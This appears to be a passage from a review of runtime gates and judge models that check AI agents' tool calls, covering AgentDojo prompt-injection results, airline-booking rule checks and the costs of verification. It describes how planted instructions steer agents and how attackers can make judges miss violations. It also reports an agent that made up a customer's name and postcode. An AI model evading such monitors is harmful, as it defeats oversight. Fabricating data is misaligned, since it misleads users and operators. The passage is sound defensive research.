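Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. At a threshold of 0, the gate misses nothing because it blocks every email to an unapproved recipient.

A classical result of Neyman and Pearson implies that the information available to the gate sets a lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate. The best rule compares how likely that information would be for a violating email with how likely it would be for a compliant one. Ray points out that no combination of judges can do better with the same information. Most judges presumably fall short of the best rule, so a more capable judge can reduce both kinds of error. Once a judge matches the best rule, only more information, such as the messages that led to the email,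 can help.

Small miss rates add up over a long task. Suppose each of 20 proposals has a 10% chance of being a violation, and the judge misses 5% of violations, independently each time. The chance that at least one violation gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

If that violation is an email, nobody can unsend it. Irreversibility therefore makes each missed violation more harmful, but the judge's accuracy determines how often it misses one.

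### Testing judges on fixed examples

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were goals that the benchmark's attacker tries to plant. He measured each judge's AUC, which is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen attacker's goal a higher score than a randomly chosen user task, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. The judges included Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3, which all date from 2025, so current models may do better.

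Larger models didn't consistently score higher. After adjusting for multiple comparisons, Ray found no judge reliably better than Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model with an AUC of 0.813. The test was too small to detect most AUC differences below about 0.10, so capability may still make a difference. Ray estimates that detecting a difference of 0.05 would take roughly 269 to 1,977 items, depending on the judge.

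The judges also received only the instruction, without the tool call or the conversation before it. An instruction to pay somebody is acceptable if it comes from the user but a violation if it comes from a planted document, and even a perfect reader can't tell which it is from the instruction alone.

In another experiment, Ray gave the judges this missing information. He showed them 123 tool calls, each in two versions with the same text. The instruction behind the call came from the user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other. The last column of the table shows how often judges of different sizes scored the unauthorised version higher, counting ties as half. The other columns come from a separate set of 60 labelled tool calls.

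| Judge's size in parameters | AUC on 60 tool calls | False blocks at a 10% miss target | Unauthorised version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.53 | 100% | 50.0% |
| 3 billion | 0.92 | 58% | 56.1% |
| 7 billion | 0.98 | 3% | 96.7% |
| 32 billion | 0.998 | 4% | not tested |

The larger judges did much better here, which shows that capability can make a large difference when the judge has the information it needs. But the test sets are small and much tidier than real correspondence, so the figures don't predict how well a judge would recognise private data in a company's email.

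Ray also chose thresholds from examples, aiming to miss at most a given share of violations. At a target of 5%, the resulting rule blocked everything for all 23 judges, and would have done so even for a perfect judge, because there were too few violations to set a threshold. The method sorts the scores of n known violations and uses the kth smallest as the threshold, where k is 0.05(n + 1) rounded down. Ray split the data in half, which left only 17 or 18 violations for choosing the threshold. That makes k equal to 0, and the method then blocks everything. Setting a threshold would have taken at least 19 violations.

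At a target miss rate of 10%, the method set the threshold at the lowest score of any known violation. With Gemma-2-9B as the judge, the gate missed 1.0% of violations but blocked 78.0% of compliant instructions. At a target of 20%, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so the data don't confirm that it met the target.

Longer tasks need more examples. To keep the risk for a 20-step task below 5%, the simplest version of the method allows a 0.25% risk per step, which requires at least 399 examples of known violations. Ray also describes a version that uses whole tasks as examples and doesn't have to divide the risk target among the steps.

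All of these versions assume that violations in actual use resemble the examples. An attacker can undermine this assumption with text that makes the judge miss more violations. The daily cap doesn't have this weakness, because the gate adds up amounts and doesn't interpret text.

### How blocking changes later proposals

A test on fixed examples doesn't show what an agent does after a gate blocks one of its actions. The agent may give up, find an acceptable way to finish the task, or try the same thing by another route. Ray illustrates this with two imaginary systems whose judges have the same error rates and whose agents behave identically when nothing is blocked. After a block, one agent stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. A company that had only the judges' scores and logs from runs without a gate couldn't tell the two systems apart, although the second needs more blocking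 to stay safe.

He also ran gates inside a working agent, a 7-billion-parameter model. The agent carried out AgentDojo's banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, with an attacker's instructions planted in what it read. Each row of the table covers 949 runs.

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 (4.7%) | 0% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion judge, threshold 0.7 | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |
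| 3-billion judge, threshold 0.5 | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |

The gate with the smaller judge prevented most attacks, but only by blocking most calls. The gate with the larger judge blocked far fewer calls, and its effect on attacks across the four groups of tasks wasn't statistically significant. Because the gates used different thresholds, these results don't show that the smaller judge was better at recognising attacks.

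The downside of heavy blocking is clearest in the office tasks, which made up 560 of the 949 runs. No attack succeeded in any of these runs, even without a gate. The gate with the smaller judge still blocked 85% of their calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

Good scores on fixed examples also didn't guarantee good results when the judge checked a running agent's calls. Ray tried Gemma-2-9B as the judge on the banking tasks. At the setting that blocked most, the gate stopped 35% of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144, and task completion fell from 41% to 33%.

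Ray then reran 389 pairs of a user task and an attack, with and without each gate. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changed the agent's later behaviour. That is plausible, but results also varied between runs without any gate, with 45 attacks succeeding on these tasks in the original runs and 38 in the rerun. Repeated runs without a gate would show how many of the attacks that succeeded only with a gate were due to chance.

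Since agents react to blocks, a gate with a fallible judge can benefit from remembering what it has blocked. Under the theorem, this memory adds nothing, because the oracle is always right. Ray gives a small model in which it helps a lot:

1. The agent's first proposal gets a high score with probability 0.4 and a low score with probability 0.6. A high-scoring proposal is a violation 80% of the time, and a low-scoring one 20% of the time.
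2. If the gate allows the proposal, the episode ends. If the gate blocks it, the agent makes a second proposal, which always gets the same low score.
3. The second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the first score was high, and only 2% of the time if it was low.

Suppose the gate may let a violation through in at most 5% of episodes. A gate that keeps the first score blocks 0.55 compliant proposals per episode on average. A gate that uses only the current score and whether this is the first or second proposal blocks 0.86, and a gate with one fixed threshold blocks 1.14. All three use the same judge, so a company can reduce false blocks by improving how the gate uses the judge's scores, as well as by buying a better judge.

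### Exact checks on airline bookings

Many rules don't need a judge. In the τ²-bench airline tasks, the booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's written rules forbid. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures left the database in a wrong state without any error message, so neither the agent nor its operator would have noticed anything wrong in the record of the run.

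Their four gates read the database before each change and apply fixed rules, without calling another model. A rejected call has no effect, and the agent receives a reason and can try something else. With the gates, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a replication with 15 new runs per task, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

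So better enforcement can increase task success, at least where a forbidden change would make the task fail. The gates also made the weaker agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs from 8.0% to 26.0%. In one task, the user gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gates succeeded in all 16 runs, compared with at most one without them, because the gate relied on the database rather than on what the user said.

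The researchers counted a gate's rejection of a call as correct if the benchmark's reference solution did not include that call.

| What the gate checks | Calls rejected | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|
| The booking may be cancelled | 161 | 161 |
| The agent has read the record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| The baggage change follows the rules | 42 | 2 |
| The number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 |

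The baggage gate always makes the same decision about the same call and booking, yet almost all of its rejections were wrong. The problem was in the rule that the researchers had written, and a better judge wouldn't have helped because the gate doesn't use one. Language models don't reliably write correct rules either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

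The airline result has other limits. The researchers tested the gates on the same 50 tasks they used to write them. Part of the improvement may come from the reasons the gates returned, which also included what the agent should do differently. If a gate's code fails, the system lets the call through unchecked. When the researchers tried similar gates on eight retail tasks, where the tools already reject most forbidden requests, success fell slightly, from 62.5% to 57.8%, which could be due to chance.

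Nguyen, in *VerAct*, compared exact and model-based checks more directly, over 28,080 episodes with four language models. The rules included medication limits, financial thresholds and steps that had to come first. When a language model proposed the actions and a symbolic checker verified them, the agents succeeded in 80.1% of episodes and broke no rules. With guardrails based on generated code, they succeeded in 15.4%. Having language models verify their own actions reduced performance by 41%, which Nguyen attributes mainly to arithmetic errors and confusion about time.

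As with Soteria, one would expect zero violations from a correct checker. The comparison is still useful for rules like the daily cap, where a few lines of code can add up payments more reliably than a language model. It doesn't show that symbolic checks can replace a judge for the private-data rule.

### What enforcement costs

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, were more pessimistic about enforcement. They ran 2,970 episodes of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks with two fairly small models. In some runs, the model also acted as a verifier that could reject its own proposals. The table compares runs without a verifier to runs in which the verifier had the written policy. "Safe success" means the agent completed the task without breaking any of the procedural rules.

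| Model and tasks | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, verifier | Safe success, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden proposals, according to Sah and colleagues, yet safe success stayed below 5%. Safe success was also close to zero without the verifier, and overall success hardly changed, so the low rate doesn't show that enforcement prevented agents from finishing their tasks. The clear drawback was extra computation, since planning and verification together increased the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8.

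The verifier wasn't a sound gate either. The system accepted the agent's last proposal after three rejections in a row, but this happened in only 28 episodes, so the verifier itself must have approved most of the forbidden actions that took effect. Invented identifiers were a common violation with or without the verifier. In one retail run without it, the user hesitated to give personal details, so the agent made up a name and postcode, and the customer lookup tool accepted them. Sah and colleagues recommend a program that checks whether each identifier came from an earlier tool result. A gate that stores those results can do this check exactly, so preventing this failure doesn't require a better judge.

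How well an agent recovers from a block does depend on the agent. Sah and colleagues found that an agent rejected three times in a row had received the same reason each time and was repeating itself. Reddy and colleagues report an airline task in which the gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o mini, which failed all five runs. The gate enforced its rule every time, but a more capable agent might have found an allowed way to finish.

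The evidence on these costs is still thin. Dantas and colleagues note that the finding of high interception and low safe success comes from this study alone. They give seven of the nine main claims in their review the lowest of four certainty grades.

Blocking can also cause harm directly. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues describe an agent steering a car towards an obstacle. If a guardrail only blocks the agent's output, the car crashes. They therefore train a guardrail to predict whether an action will make a later failure unavoidable and to replace any such action with a safer one. In simulated driving and online shopping, they report that this guardrail improved both safety and task performance compared with guardrails that only block. A more capable model could prevent more harm in this role if it predicted consequences better.

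An invoice due on Friday is a milder case of the same problem. If a gate blocks the payment on Friday and nobody reviews it until Monday, the company pays late and may owe a fee. The daily cap still holds, because the record contains no excessive transfer.

### Which limit applies to which rule

What limits a gate depends on the rule it has to enforce.

| Rule | What limits the gate | What a more capable model can improve |
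|---|---|---|
| Daily cap; nothing sent after revocation | Mistakes in the rule, the stored record or the clock | The agent proposes fewer violations and recovers better from blocks |
| No private data to unapproved recipients | The judge's errors and the information it receives | The judge makes fewer misses and false blocks |
| Confirmation some time after payment | The gate can't hold the payment back | The agent leaves fewer payments unconfirmed |
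| Supplier's confirmation within 24 hours | The gate can't make the supplier act | The agent may choose more reliable suppliers |

The claim that capability isn't the limit is therefore closest to the truth for the confirmation rules. A better assistant might confirm 9,999 payments out of 10,000, but the gate still couldn't guarantee that the remaining one would be confirmed. If the company issues the confirmations itself, a monitor that can hold each payment until its confirmation is issued would give that guarantee, even with a much weaker assistant.

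The claim is wrong for the private-data rule. That rule is already a safety property, so being able to hold an email back wouldn't make it any more enforceable in theory. Holding the email for an hour would help only if the gate used that time to get a better answer, for example from a person or a more capable judge. If the email can't wait, its privacy depends on the answer the judge can give immediately.
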